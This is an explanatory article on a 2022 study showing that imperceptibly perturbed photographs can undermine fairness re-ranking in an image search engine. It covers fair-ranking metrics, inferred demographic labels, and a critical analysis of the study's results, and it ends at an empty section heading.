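# The 2022 study by Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson on subverting fair image search

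## Fair ranking and its need for demographic data, up to 2021

Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022), in *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, built an image search engine that reorders its results to represent demographic groups fairly, then made the results unfair by adding slightly altered photographs to the engine's index. Light-skinned men, already the majority, rose in the results and gained attention, while the relevance of the results hardly changed. Ghosh and Wilson worked at Northeastern University in Boston, and Jagielski at Google Research. Fair ranking systems have from the start needed some signal of who belongs to which group, and the attack exploits the fact that this signal can be wrong.

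### How image search ranks people

An image search engine has to compare words with pictures. It does so through embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar items get similar numbers. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, give the usual comparison, cosine similarity:

S = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

Here v is the embedding of the image and c is the embedding of the query. S is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The engine can compute the image embeddings in advance, so a new query requires one new embedding and many quick comparisons.

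Many engines add a second step. *Retrieve Fast, Rerank Smart* (2021) describes a design in which a fast model picks the top k images by cosine similarity, then a slower, more precise model processes the query together with each of these images and scores how well they match. The 2022 study's engine also works this way and sorts its images by the second score.

The output can lean heavily towards one group even though nothing in this procedure refers to gender or skin colour. Wang and colleagues removed gendered words from image captions ("a man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet") and used the captions as queries. Nearly 70% of the images returned were of men. For "a person is cooking", only two of the top ten showed women. They blame the training data. One of their two models learned from gender-imbalanced batches, and the other from uncurated pairs of images and text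 from the web. A ranking also keeps only the order of the scores, so a small average advantage for one group can be enough to fill the first page with its members. In the 2022 study, light-skinned men dominated all three relevance-sorted lists.

Kay and colleagues found that Google Image Search showed men and women in stereotypical roles for queries about occupations, and that these results reinforced the stereotypes in viewers. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019) cite this work in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*.

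Fair re-ranking reorders a relevance model's results, without changing the model, so that groups are better represented near the top. The best-known industrial example comes from LinkedIn. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) described several such algorithms for the search tool that recruiters use. They preferred re-ranking because it works with any model and because business rules that run after the model cannot undo it. Re-ranking still requires someone to choose a target mix of groups. LinkedIn used the gender mix among candidates who met the recruiter's criteria, whereas a different notion of fairness would use the mix among all candidates.

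### Skew, attention and NDCG

Skew measures representation. It is a group's share of the top k results divided by its share of all candidates, so 1 is proportional, 0.5 means half the expected presence and 2 means double. (LinkedIn's researchers take the logarithm of this ratio, which makes 0 the fair value. Ghosh and his co-authors use the plain ratio.)

Skew has a blind spot, because a group can hold its full share of the top ten and still occupy the bottom of it. Attention, the share of viewers' notice that a result receives, covers this. At rank k it is

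Attention = 100 × (1 − p)^(k−1) × p

where p is the fraction of all attention that goes to the first result. Earlier work mostly let attention fall with the logarithm of the rank, which is too slow. As Sapiezynski and colleagues point out, on a list of 100 results that would give the last eight together more attention than the first. The right p depends on the site, since a recruiter reads further down a list than someone who wants one picture. The 2022 study sets p at 0.36, from an estimate that the top Google result gets 36.4% of clicks.

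If women are 40% of the candidates and hold four of the top ten places, at ranks 7 to 10, their skew is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, which is perfect. With p = 0.36, the first result gets 36 points of attention, the second 23, the seventh 2.5 and the tenth 0.65. The six men average about 15.5 points each and the four women about 1.4, so the men get roughly eleven times as much attention on average, even though the list is fair by skew.

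NDCG, a standard score for how relevant a ranked list is, adds up the relevance scores and gives more weight to higher ranks:

NDCG = (1/Z) × Σ sᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Here sᵢ is the relevance score of the item at rank i, and Z is a normalising constant. In LinkedIn's version, Z is the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect order scores 1. The formula does not include group membership, so swapping one person for another with a similar relevance score barely changes NDCG, even if the two belong to different groups.

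### DetConstSort and the labels it needs

Ghosh and Wilson used DetConstSort (deterministic constrained sorting), one of LinkedIn's algorithms, in 2021 and again in 2022. For every rank k, it requires the top k results to include at least p × k members, rounded down, of a group with target share p. A group with a 30% share must therefore have at least one member in the top four, two in the top seven and three in the top ten.

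To build the list, the algorithm raises a counter k from zero. Whenever some group's minimum goes up, it takes that group's highest-scoring unused candidate and puts the candidate in the next empty place. It then moves the candidate up past anyone with a lower score, as long as the swap does not push that other person below the last rank at which their own group's minimum still holds. The result is the relevance order, bent only as far as the minimums require. The whole procedure starts from a table of labels, one for each candidate, and it has no means of checking them. (FMMR, a re-ranker from the e-commerce company Shopify, works from image embeddings and needs no such table.)

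LinkedIn deployed a simpler algorithm, DetGreedy, which is designed to meet the same minimums but can miss them when there are four or more groups. In a three-week trial in 2018, Geyik and colleagues gave half of the recruiters the re-ranked lists. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%, with no significant change in how many messages recruiters sent or how many candidates accepted. The system relied on *inferred* gender, so the 95% presumably reflects LinkedIn's guesses about its members. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) found minority groups under-represented in the early ranks of many queries, but they also had to infer gender and race.

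One reason to infer demographic data is that it is hard to obtain. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 practitioners, most of them at technology companies, and almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Companies usually had data on gender and age, but few outside employment, healthcare and some financial services had data on race. This was partly because European privacy law gives race special protection and partly because legal teams preferred not to collect more than a product strictly needed. One product manager said that at every assessment "people ask, 'Where's race?'" Olulana, Cachel and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden or Inferred*, give the example of consumer lending in the United States, where the law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but also largely forbids them to collect the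 data that would show whether they do.

When demographic data is missing, the obvious alternative is to infer it, using a model to guess a person's race, skin tone or gender from a name, address or photograph. American lenders and health insurers use a method called BISG, which estimates race from surname and address. There is little alternative for photographs from the web, because they come without labels and paying people to annotate millions of them costs too much. It is unclear how common inference is. Andrus and colleagues heard that companies had tried it but seldom deployed it, and that privacy teams disapproved of it, though LinkedIn and the lenders are large exceptions.

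### What wrong labels do to a fair ranking

Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) ran the first systematic test of fair ranking on guessed demographic labels in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*. They chose the DetConstSort algorithm because its designers had proved that it always meets its minimum for each group, however many groups there are. Any unfairness in the output would therefore come from the labels.

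They first simulated six population mixes, ranging from an even three-way split to 60% Asian, 20% Black, 10% White and 10% Hispanic people. For each mix, they generated 1,000 people per group with random relevance scores and used DetConstSort to build a list of 300. They repeated this 100 times at each level of label accuracy, from 10% to 100%. They measured fairness with two metrics. NDKL is a rank-weighted distance between the mix in the list and the target mix, where 0 is ideal. The attention bias ratio divides the average attention of the worst-off group by that of the best-off group, where 1 is ideal; it would be about 0.09 for the ten images in the example above.

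Representation and attention both got worse as label errors rose, by an amount that depended on the population. With fairly even three-way mixes, representation stayed close to target even when labels were poor, but attention did not. The hardest case was a population with a clear majority and three small minorities. (The paper's text calls this mix E, but mix E is an even four-way split and the description fits mix F.) At some error rates, the re-ranked list was less fair than the original. NDCG did not drop significantly.

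Simulated people have random scores, so Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson then tested three real rankings: 3,251 chess players by rating, 3,308 American startup founders by the early-stage funding they had raised, and 1,115 equestrian athletes by rating. They inferred race or ethnicity from names with EthCNN, Ethnicolr and NamePrism, gender from names with Genderize, and both from photographs with DeepFace. On test data with known labels, the tools tended to classify members of minorities as White, and DeepFace tended to classify women as men. For each ranking, they compared the untreated list, an "oracle" list that DetConstSort made from the best labels available, and four lists that it made from inferred labels.

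The results were worst for chess, where all four inferred lists were much less fair than the oracle, and the one that used EthCNN was less fair than the untreated list. NDCG was the same throughout, so an operator who monitored only relevance would not have noticed the problem.

A few labelling errors explain part of this. EthCNN labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White. DetConstSort reserves places for Hispanic men in line with their share, and fills each place with the highest-rated player labelled Hispanic. White and Asian men were over-represented at the top of the untreated list, so the 17 men mislabelled as Hispanic were probably rated highly enough to take many of the reserved places. The three mislabelled Hispanic men had to compete for places as White men. The re-ranked list therefore met the minimum for players labelled Hispanic, but players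 who were actually Hispanic had a smaller presence than in the untreated list.

Labelling errors can also leave a group over-represented, as happened with Black men among the founders. NamePrism labelled three high-scoring Black men as Asian or White, so DetConstSort counted too few Black men near the top and moved two low-scoring ones to very high ranks. The equestrian lists came closer to the oracle on the summary measures, but these can hide a group that gained nothing from the correction. Asian men stayed under-represented in every list except the NamePrism one, because the other tools kept confusing Asian and White men.

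The "oracle" labels in these case studies are less reliable than the name suggests. Gender came from the athletes' and founders' own profiles, but for race the researchers asked three crowd workers to judge each photograph and used the majority answer, which they call "perceived" race. Some of the errors they count against a name-based tool are therefore disagreements between the tool's guess and the crowd workers' guess. The simulations do not have this weakness, and their results point in the same direction.

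Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson concluded that developers should not feed inferred labels to a fair ranking algorithm unless the inferences are extremely accurate. A later retest by Olulana and colleagues supports a slightly weaker version of this warning. They flipped gender labels at rates from 0% to 100% in four datasets, including marathon runners and professional basketball players, and fairness again fell as errors rose. But DetConstSort tolerated errors better than models that build fairness into their training, and using inferred gender worked better than ignoring gender as long as errors stayed below about 10%. The most complete of the three commercial name services they tried got 3% to 6% of people wrong, which is within that limit. However, their study covers only one attribute with two groups, and race is harder to infer from a name or a face.

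One remedy is to build the expected error rate into the ranking method, as *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2022) does for random errors. The 2021 study had already noted two drawbacks. Such a ranker is fair only on average over many lists, so it may still be unfair to someone applying for one job, and it must allow for the error rate of the group that the tool classifies least accurately. It also needs an error rate that can be measured beforehand and stays constant.

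That last condition fails if a person chooses the errors, and research on image models had long offered a way to do so. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a model produce a wrong output. For a photograph, an attacker can work out how the model's output would shift if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then adjust all the pixels in the harmful direction by so little that people see the same picture. The attacker needs a model to work against, but it can be different from the one under attack, because a perturbation made against one model often works against another that does a similar task. Researchers call this transfer. By 2022 others had used perturbations against search by example image and against personalised rankings, though according to Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson nobody had aimed them at group fairness in a search engine that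 takes text queries. The 2021 study had shown that accidental errors can break a fair ranking, but it left open whether an outsider could cause such errors on purpose by changing only the pictures.

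## How the 2022 attack on a fair image search engine was built

Ghosh and colleagues assumed an attacker with limited influence and knowledge. The attacker runs an image-hosting site like Imgur or 4chan, which a search engine later crawls or accepts uploads from. The attacker can alter the pictures before publishing them but has no other influence. The engine's models are already trained, so the attacker cannot change the training data. The attacker also does not know which retrieval model or fairness algorithm the engine uses, or what other images are in its index. The altered pictures must stay relevant to the query and look normal to users.

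The engine re-ranks only the images that match a query, so this attacker could target a few sensitive queries by controlling only a share of the images for those queries. The study also considers an intruder who has broken into the engine and can alter every image in it. The intruder could in principle attack the engine's own models directly, but the experiments use the same perturbation method for both attackers.

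The experiments give the attacker one advantage that the threat model leaves out. Ghosh and colleagues trained the attacker's model on photographs from the same public collection as the engine's index, although they first removed the ones that appeared in the re-ranked lists. A real attacker would have to guess what kinds of photographs the index contains.

### Earlier attacks on fairness

Before 2022, most attacks on fairness relied on poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model treats groups differently. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) targeted disparate impact, which is the share of an unprivileged group that gets the favourable outcome divided by the corresponding share of the privileged group. A common American rule of thumb is that this ratio should be at least 0.8. They added a few training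 examples, adjusting each one in the direction that most widened the gap between the groups. They tested the attack on synthetic data and on records of more than 6,000 people from a dataset for predicting reoffending. Overall accuracy changed little, which makes the attack hard to notice. It also worked without access to the target model, when they built the examples against a substitute they had trained on similar data.

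Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, described two other methods. Their anchoring attack places false examples next to real ones, with the same gender but the opposite label. In a credit dataset, it would add near-copies of women with good credit, labeled "bad", and of men with bad credit, labeled "good". Their influence attack chooses examples that strengthen the statistical link between gender and the model's decision. They also found that older poisoning attacks, which aim only at accuracy, are poorly suited to damaging fairness. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) presented a framework for attacking accuracy and fairness together.

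The closest precedent for the search attack is probably Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, because there the fairness rule itself made the models vulnerable. They studied classifiers that must satisfy equalised odds, which requires both groups to have the same error rate among people with the same true outcome. The more strictly they enforced this rule, the more damage an attacker could do. The rule gives a small group as much weight as a large one, so a few bad examples in the smallest group, with that group's rarest label, can distort the whole model. The poisoned models were also less fair on new data, even though they still satisfied the rule on the training data. However, the attacker in this study knows a great deal, including the clean training data, the structure of the model and the fairness rule.

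Someone who only publishes pictures after training has ended cannot do any of this and needs a test-time attack, which alters the inputs to a finished model. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) had shown in *Fairness Through Robustness* that such attacks can affect groups unequally. They measured how far each group's correctly classified images were from the point where the model would change its answer, and in almost all cases some groups were closer than others. In one example, a small change to a photograph of a Black woman altered the age group a model predicted, while a change of the same size to a photograph of a white man did not.

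Ghosh and colleagues point out that this harm affects only altered images. Ranking is different because the number of top places is limited. An altered image that moves up pushes an unaltered one down, so an attacker can lower people's positions in the results without altering their photographs.

### The engine and its fair re-ranker

The engine's first component is a multimodal transformer, a neural network that processes text and images together. It follows the two-step design of *Retrieve Fast, Rerank Smart* and gives each retrieved image a relevance score. The attack targets FMMR (Fair Maximal Marginal Relevance), the Shopify algorithm that reorders the scored images, rather than the transformer, which has no fairness objective. The study uses LinkedIn's DetConstSort only as a secondary comparison.

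FMMR adapts an older method for avoiding repetition in search results. Goldstein and Carbonell, in *Summarization*, give the example of a reader who searches a news archive for airline disasters and finds that the first thirty or so articles are all about the same crash. Their method, maximal marginal relevance, builds the list one item at a time and always picks the item D with the highest value of

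λ × Sim₁(D, Q) − (1 − λ) × max Sim₂(D, D′)

Q is the query, and Sim₁ measures how relevant D is to it. Sim₂ measures how similar D is to an item D′ already on the list, and the maximum selects the most similar one. The parameter λ sets the weight on relevance, from a ranking by diversity alone at λ = 0 to an ordinary relevance ranking at λ = 1.

Karako and Manggala (2018), in *Using Image Fairness Representations in Diversity-Based Re-ranking for Recommendations*, kept this formula but changed the meaning of similarity. They computed embeddings for labelled photographs of men and women and averaged them within each group, which gave one typical embedding per group. They then defined the similarity of two images i and i′ as

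Sim₂(i, i′) = −Σᵥ |d(i, v) − d(i′, v)|

where v runs over the group averages and d is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between embeddings. Two images count as similar if they are about equally far from each group average. A candidate gets a bonus if its distances differ from those of every image already on the list.

Suppose the list so far contains one photograph of a man, at distance 10 from the average for men and 14 from the average for women. A second man's photograph has distances of 10.5 and 13.8, so its bonus is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A woman's photograph has distances of 13 and 11, so its bonus is 3 + 3 = 6. Karako and Manggala's version defines relevance as minus the distance to the query image. Suppose this is −9 for the man's photograph and −12 for the woman's. With λ = 0.14, the man's photograph scores 0.14 × (−9) + 0.86 × 0.7 = −0.66 and the woman's scores 0.14 × (−12) + 0.86 × 6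 = 3.48. The woman's photograph comes next, even though it is less relevant. If someone altered the second man's photograph so that its distances became 13 and 11, its bonus would also be 6, and it would rank above the woman's photograph because it is more relevant.

Ghosh and colleagues used the same λ as in this example, 0.14. It gives relevance a weight of 14% and the fairness bonus 86%, so a shift in an image's embedding can greatly affect its ranking. They took the value from Karako and Manggala, who had tuned it on a single query image. The ten images most similar to the query were all of men. After re-ranking with λ = 0.14, nine of the ten results were still relevant and half of the people shown were women. In that test, relevance and fairness were both distances between embeddings from the same network. The 2022 engine instead uses the transformer's score for relevance, which may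 be on a different scale, so 0.14 may not balance relevance and fairness in the same way.

FMMR uses image embeddings in place of demographic labels. In the 2022 study, these embeddings came from Faster R-CNN, InceptionV3 or ResNet18, three networks trained for general image recognition rather than to identify demographic groups. Labels are used only for the reference photographs that determine the group averages (291 of men and 458 of women in Shopify's test). Ghosh and colleagues therefore describe FMMR as a form of indirect demographic inference. Because FMMR has no list of labels to falsify and its formula sets no target share for any group, an attacker has to change a photograph's embedding to change the ranking.

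### Training against face classifiers

The attacker does not know which network computes those embeddings, or even that the engine uses FMMR. Ghosh and colleagues therefore trained the attack against two publicly available models that guess race and gender from a face, DeepFace and FairFace. For DeepFace, they used serengil's public Python library *deepface*, whose race and gender classifiers were trained on roughly 22,000 samples. FairFace comes from Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), who collected 108,501 images with a balanced mix of races because existing face datasets consisted mostly of white faces.

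Both models output race, but the study is about skin tone, and Ghosh and colleagues could find no commercial tool that infers skin tone from photographs. They therefore used a fixed rule that converted White, East Asian and Middle Eastern to "light", and Black, South Asian and Hispanic to "dark". The mapping is crude, as they acknowledge, because many Hispanic people have light skin. The published rule also omits Southeast Asian, one of FairFace's seven race groups. These faults probably weakened the attack more than they made it look stronger, because the mapping shaped what the attacker's model learned, while the main results rely on skin-tone labels from human annotators.

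A change that fools a face classifier helps the attacker only if it transfers to FMMR, meaning that it also shifts the embeddings there. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how often perturbations transfer between networks that recognise objects. A pattern made against the network VGG-16 changed that network's answer for 94% of images. It also changed the answer of the closely related VGG-19 for 90% of images, but that of ResNet-152, which has a different design, for only 52%. A pattern made against ResNet-152 fooled the two VGG networks about 31% of the time.

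Those networks all did the same job, whereas the 2022 attack has to carry over from models that classify faces to models that learned general image recognition. The only overlap in design is that FairFace is also a ResNet. If the attack does carry over, it can work on engines with different re-rankers and different image collections.

### One generator for every image

The usual way to perturb photographs is to run a separate optimisation for each one. According to Poursaeed and colleagues, a leading method of this kind took several minutes per image, which is impractical for a large database. They instead trained a second neural network, the generator, to produce the perturbations. The generator alters a picture, the target model classifies the result, and training adjusts the generator's settings towards changes that cause the desired mistake. Once trained, the generator can perturb a new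 picture in one pass, without the target model. This took an average of 0.28 milliseconds in their test on the InceptionV3 network.

A universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image, would also take little computation. However, it only works if all images have the same dimensions, and images on the web vary in size.

A generator that only maximizes errors could leave a fair ranking unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with two groups, A and B. If the attack makes the classifier label every member of A as B and every member of B as A, every label is wrong, but the groups are still perfectly separated. The re-ranker therefore balances the same people against each other and produces the same list. In FMMR's formula, the swap exchanges each image's distance to A's average with its distance to B's average, so the sum of the two distances stays the same.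 To do harm, the errors have to fall on some groups more than others. A full swap would change the ranking, however, if the re-ranker used a fixed outside target, such as 70% men.

Their solution is the class-targeted generative adversarial perturbation, or CGAP. The attacker picks a source group yₛ and a target label yₜ, and trains the generator f to make two quantities small:

L(source) = E[ ℓ(f(x), yₜ; F) | y = yₛ ]

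L(rest) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y; F) | y ≠ yₛ ]

Here x is a photograph, y is the true group of the person in it, and F is the face classifier. ℓ is a penalty that grows as F's output for the altered picture moves away from the given label, and E is the average over photographs. L(source) is small when F assigns members of the source group to the target group. L(rest) is small when F still correctly classifies everyone else, whose pictures the generator also alters. The definition does not give the weight of each quantity.

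Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson also allow two looser versions of the attack. The attacker can choose several source groups at once, or can drop the target label and accept any wrong label for the source group. If every image ends up with the same label, the re-ranker has no groups to balance and produces something close to the original relevance order. In FMMR, the equivalent case is that all images have the same distances to the group averages, which makes the fairness bonus zero for every image.

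Ghosh and colleagues trained generators for four objectives:

- **Any → light men.** The classifier should label everyone as a light-skinned man.
- **Light men → any.** It should mislabel light-skinned men, and any wrong label will do.
- **Dark men → light men.** It should label dark-skinned men as light-skinned men.
- **Light men → dark men.** It should label light-skinned men as dark-skinned men.

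The "Light men → dark men" objective resembles the labelling errors in the chess rankings of the 2021 study, where mislabelled, highly rated players took places the algorithm had reserved for a minority. "Dark men → light men" reverses that error, so one might expect the opposite effect. None of the four objectives singles out women, who are affected only as part of "any".

To limit visible change, every generator could change each pixel's red, green and blue values, which range from 0 to 255, by at most 10, or about 4% of the range. Under the same limit, the generator built by Poursaeed and colleagues had changed InceptionV3's classification of 98% of images. Ghosh and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible to humans, but they did not report a test with human viewers.

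## What the 2022 experiments found and what they leave unexplained

The engine searched photographs from COCO, a public Microsoft collection of everyday scenes. The demographic labels came from *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), for which Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky had paid crowd workers to judge the people in 15,762 COCO images. Three workers judged each person's gender and rated their skin colour on a six-point scale, and the majority decided. Points 1 to 3 counted as light and 4 to 6 as dark. The person who appeared largest in an image usually determined its label.

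Ghosh and colleagues kept 8,692 of these images: 5,216 of light-skinned men (60%), 2,536 of light-skinned women (29%), 714 of dark-skinned men (8%) and 226 of dark-skinned women (under 3%). Some of these images probably show several people, although Ghosh and colleagues describe them as the images that contain one person. Zhao and colleagues counted 226 images of dark-skinned women in their entire set, and the other three numbers also roughly fit their percentages for that set.

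The three queries, "tennis player", "person eating pizza" and "person at table", returned 131, 75 and 124 images respectively. They name no gender or ethnicity, and their words are common in COCO captions. FMMR then re-ranked each list three times, once with each embedding network, producing nine fair lists. The paper calls these the oracle lists and measures every attack against them.

The researchers trained eight generators, one for each combination of two face classifiers and four training objectives. They used each generator to alter 20%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the images that matched a query. For the pizza query, 20% was just 15 images. They then re-ranked the images and examined the top 10, 15, 20, 45 and 50. This gave 1,440 combinations of generator, embedding network, query, share of altered images and list length. The paper reports averages over most of these, so the attack may have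 been much stronger or weaker in individual cases.

### How much the rankings changed

The study sums up each attack in one number, attack effectiveness (η), calculated separately for skew and for attention:

η = (% change for light-skinned men) − (lowest % change among the other three groups)

If light-skinned men gain 10% in attention and the group that does worst loses 40%, η is 50. An η of 50 therefore does not mean that light-skinned men received 50% more attention.

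With 20% of the images altered, η for attention was about 30. With all of them altered, it exceeded 50 at some list lengths. The effect on skew shrank as the list grew, partly because a longer list includes more of the candidates. The top 50 for the pizza query contains two thirds of all 75 candidates, so no ordering can make its mix very different from the mix of candidates. Attention does not even out in this way, because the first five results receive about 89% of it regardless of list length, and η for attention rose slightly as the list grew.

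NDCG, the relevance score, never changed by more than 0.7%. A small change is to be expected, because an attack that pushes a fair list back towards the relevance order should raise NDCG only slightly, if at all. Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson do not say whether the engine calculated new relevance scores for the altered photographs. If it reused the old scores, the test could not have detected a photograph that the attack had made less relevant.

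The attack worked about equally well whether the generator had trained against DeepFace or FairFace. Among the embedding networks, Faster R-CNN was slightly easier to attack and ResNet18 slightly harder, even though FairFace is itself a ResNet. Results varied more by query. "Tennis player" had the least fair results, and light-skinned people also had their largest lead in relevance for that query before re-ranking. The attack did the least damage to attention for "person eating pizza", the only query for which minority groups had the higher relevance scores.

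η has two weaknesses that make these numbers hard to interpret. The first is that it compares light-skinned men with whichever group does worst, so random reshuffling can produce a positive value. Suppose a fair top ten contains six light-skinned men, two light-skinned women and two dark-skinned men. If one of the dark-skinned men drops out and a light-skinned woman replaces him, dark-skinned men lose 50%, light-skinned men stay level and η for skew is 50. If a light-skinned woman drops out and a dark-skinned man replaces her, η is also 50. Small groups make this problem worse. If dark-skinned women are as rare in the pizza results as in the whole collection, there are only about two of them, and moving one can change their numbers by half.

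The other weakness is that η measures the change from FMMR's list, which need not be proportional. Suppose light-skinned men are 60% of the candidates and FMMR gives them five of the top ten places. An attack that gives them a sixth place raises their skew from 0.83 to 1, the ideal value. But η is 40, because their share has risen by 20% and the share of everyone else (treated here as one group) has fallen by 20%. The study does not publish the skew of its oracle lists, so readers cannot tell how much of the measured harm comes from changes that made the lists more proportional.

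### Why opposite attacks had the same result

All four objectives worked about equally well. This surprised the researchers because two of the objectives, "Dark men → light men" and "Light men → dark men", are opposites. Ghosh and colleagues explain the result with a small example, and the same reasoning works with made-up numbers.

In a hypothetical search, twelve images are ranked by relevance, with light-skinned people at ranks 1 to 8 and dark-skinned people at ranks 9 to 12. The re-ranker must fill the top six places in proportion to each group's share of the labels. Dark-skinned people are a third of the candidates, so with correct labels they get two places and light-skinned people get four.

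Suppose the classifier mislabels images 1, 3, 5 and 7 as dark-skinned. By these labels, eight people are dark-skinned and four are light-skinned, so the re-ranker reserves four of the top six places for the "dark" group. It fills them with the most relevant members of that group, images 1, 3, 5 and 7. Images 2 and 4 take the other two places, so everyone in the top six is light-skinned.

In the opposite case, the classifier mislabels two of the four dark-skinned people as light-skinned. The re-ranker then counts only two dark-skinned people among the twelve and reserves one place for them. The five most relevant light-skinned people fill the other places.

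| Labels | Light-skinned people in top six | Dark-skinned people in top six | Skew, light | Skew, dark | η for light-skinned people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four light-skinned people misread as dark | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 50 − (−100) = 150 |
| Two dark-skinned people misread as light | 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 25 − (−50) = 75 |

In the first case, light-skinned people take places reserved for the minority, and in the second, the minority looks smaller than it is and gets fewer reserved places. These values of η are much higher than the measured ones because the example is tiny and starts from an extreme order.

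The paper's further claim that wrong labels in any direction always harm the minority is too strong, because the outcome depends on who ranks highly initially. Suppose two of the four dark-skinned people are at ranks 1 and 2 and the other two are at ranks 11 and 12. If the classifier mislabels the top two as light-skinned, they keep their places on relevance alone, and the re-ranker still reserves one place for a "dark" person, which goes to image 11. Three of the top six are now dark-skinned, and their skew is 1.5. Something similar happened to the Black startup founders in the 2021 study by Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson.

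### Targeted errors or a blurred signal

The example describes a re-ranker with proportional quotas. FMMR has no such quotas, so the example is only an analogy for it. When Karako and Manggala tested FMMR with two groups, they treated an even split between men and women as ideal, whatever the mix of candidates. Making dark-skinned people look light-skinned therefore does not lower any target in FMMR.

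Targeted errors could still harm the minority through FMMR's fairness bonus. Dark-skinned men who appear light-skinned would lose the bonus, and light-skinned men who appear dark-skinned would gain it. Both objectives would then favour light-skinned men, as the experiments found. But this explanation depends on the strong assumption that the perturbation moves FMMR's embeddings in the direction that matches the intended change of skin tone.

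A simpler possibility is that the perturbations disturb the embeddings in ways that have little to do with skin tone or gender. The bonus would then stop tracking demographic groups, and relevance would decide more of the order. In the earlier FMMR example, a woman's photograph ranked above a man's more relevant one because her bonus was 6 and his was 0.7. If a perturbation left both with a bonus of 3, the man's photograph would score 0.14 × (−9) + 0.86 × 3 = 1.32 and the woman's 0.14 × (−12) + 0.86 × 3 = 0.90, so his would come first. Light-skinned men led the original lists, so they would gain from this whatever the attacker had intended.

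An attacker who alters only some of the images could also benefit without targeting a particular group. The altered images might stand out from the unaltered ones, and FMMR favours images that stand out. If the altered images are a random sample, most of them show light-skinned men, because most of the candidates do.

The results fit this account quite well. Neither the training objective nor the face classifier made much difference, and the attack harmed fairness most on queries where light-skinned people had the largest lead in relevance. Ghosh and colleagues present the similar results across settings as a sign that the attack is robust, but the similarity could equally mean that the demographic content of the perturbations does not matter. The pattern across queries does not show which explanation is right, because in the worked example the harm from targeted errors also depends on the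 starting order.

Research on transfer gives some reason to favour the simpler account. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered 100 photographs to fool one object-recognition network and then showed them to others. The other networks classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly, depending on the pair of networks. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong label, existing methods almost never made another network give that label. Only a new method, which attacks several networks at once, often succeeded, whereas each 2022 generator was trained against a single classifier. Liu, Chen and colleagues also made changes more than twice as large as the 2022 study allowed, and found that very small changes did not transfer well.

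*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also addresses the risk of mistaking general damage for real transfer. It recommends testing untargeted transfer with changes of at most 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because larger changes can cause errors through distortion alone. The 2022 study allowed changes of up to 10. Under the limit of 4, most attacks made another model output the attacker's chosen label almost 0% of the time.

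Plain noise is probably not the whole explanation. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) also used a limit of 10 and found that random noise fooled networks far less often than a crafted pattern of the same size. The crafted patterns also worked fairly well on networks they were not made for. One made against ResNet-152 fooled five other networks on 46% to 51% of images. The patterns pushed most images towards a few "dominant" labels. If the 2022 perturbations have a similar effect, altered photographs of different people may end up with similar embeddings, which would shrink the differences that FMMR relies on. In that case, the perturbation would have to be crafted but would not need to contain any information about race or gender.

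The 2022 paper reports no comparison with random noise and no measurement of how far or in which direction the embeddings moved. Those two checks would do much to settle the question, especially alongside a test of a generator trained against a model unrelated to faces. Ghosh and colleagues share their code only with research universities and with companies whose products might be vulnerable, so not everyone can run these tests on the original system.

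Whether the perturbations only blur the signal matters more to anyone who wants to predict or prevent the attack than to the people who lose places in the ranking. If they do only blur it, the attack is easier because it requires no face classifier or demographic labels. But such an attacker cannot choose who benefits, and can do little to a search engine whose relevance order is already fair.

### Whether an attack could favour a minority

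Ghosh and colleagues conclude that their attacks appear unable to give a minority group an advantage. Their evidence is weak, because they calculated η only for light-skinned men. Suppose an attack doubles the attention that dark-skinned men receive, while light-skinned men lose 10% and light-skinned women lose 30%, the largest loss of any group. η for light-skinned men is then −10 − (−30) = 20, which looks like a success for them even though dark-skinned men gained the most. A proper test would calculate η for each group.

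Later work on classifiers shows that small changes to photographs can help a chosen group. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) studied users whom a classifier serves badly. These users pool their queries to train a copy of the classifier, compute one pattern for each correct label, and add the right pattern to their own photographs before submitting them. For gender classification on FairFace photographs, the patterns produced the correct answer nearly 100% of the time. The same patterns pushed 65% to 85% of photographs with the other gender label to the wrong answer, so the direction of the change clearly carried over from the copy to the original.

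Bhange and colleagues, however, had easier conditions. They trained their copy on the target's own outputs, and it performed the same task. Their pixel changes on FairFace could also be about three times as large as those in 2022. Nor did people compete for places, since classifying one person correctly does not prevent anyone else from being classified correctly. Their result makes a targeted attack on a ranking more plausible, but neither team produced one that favoured a minority.

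### The test on LinkedIn's re-ranker

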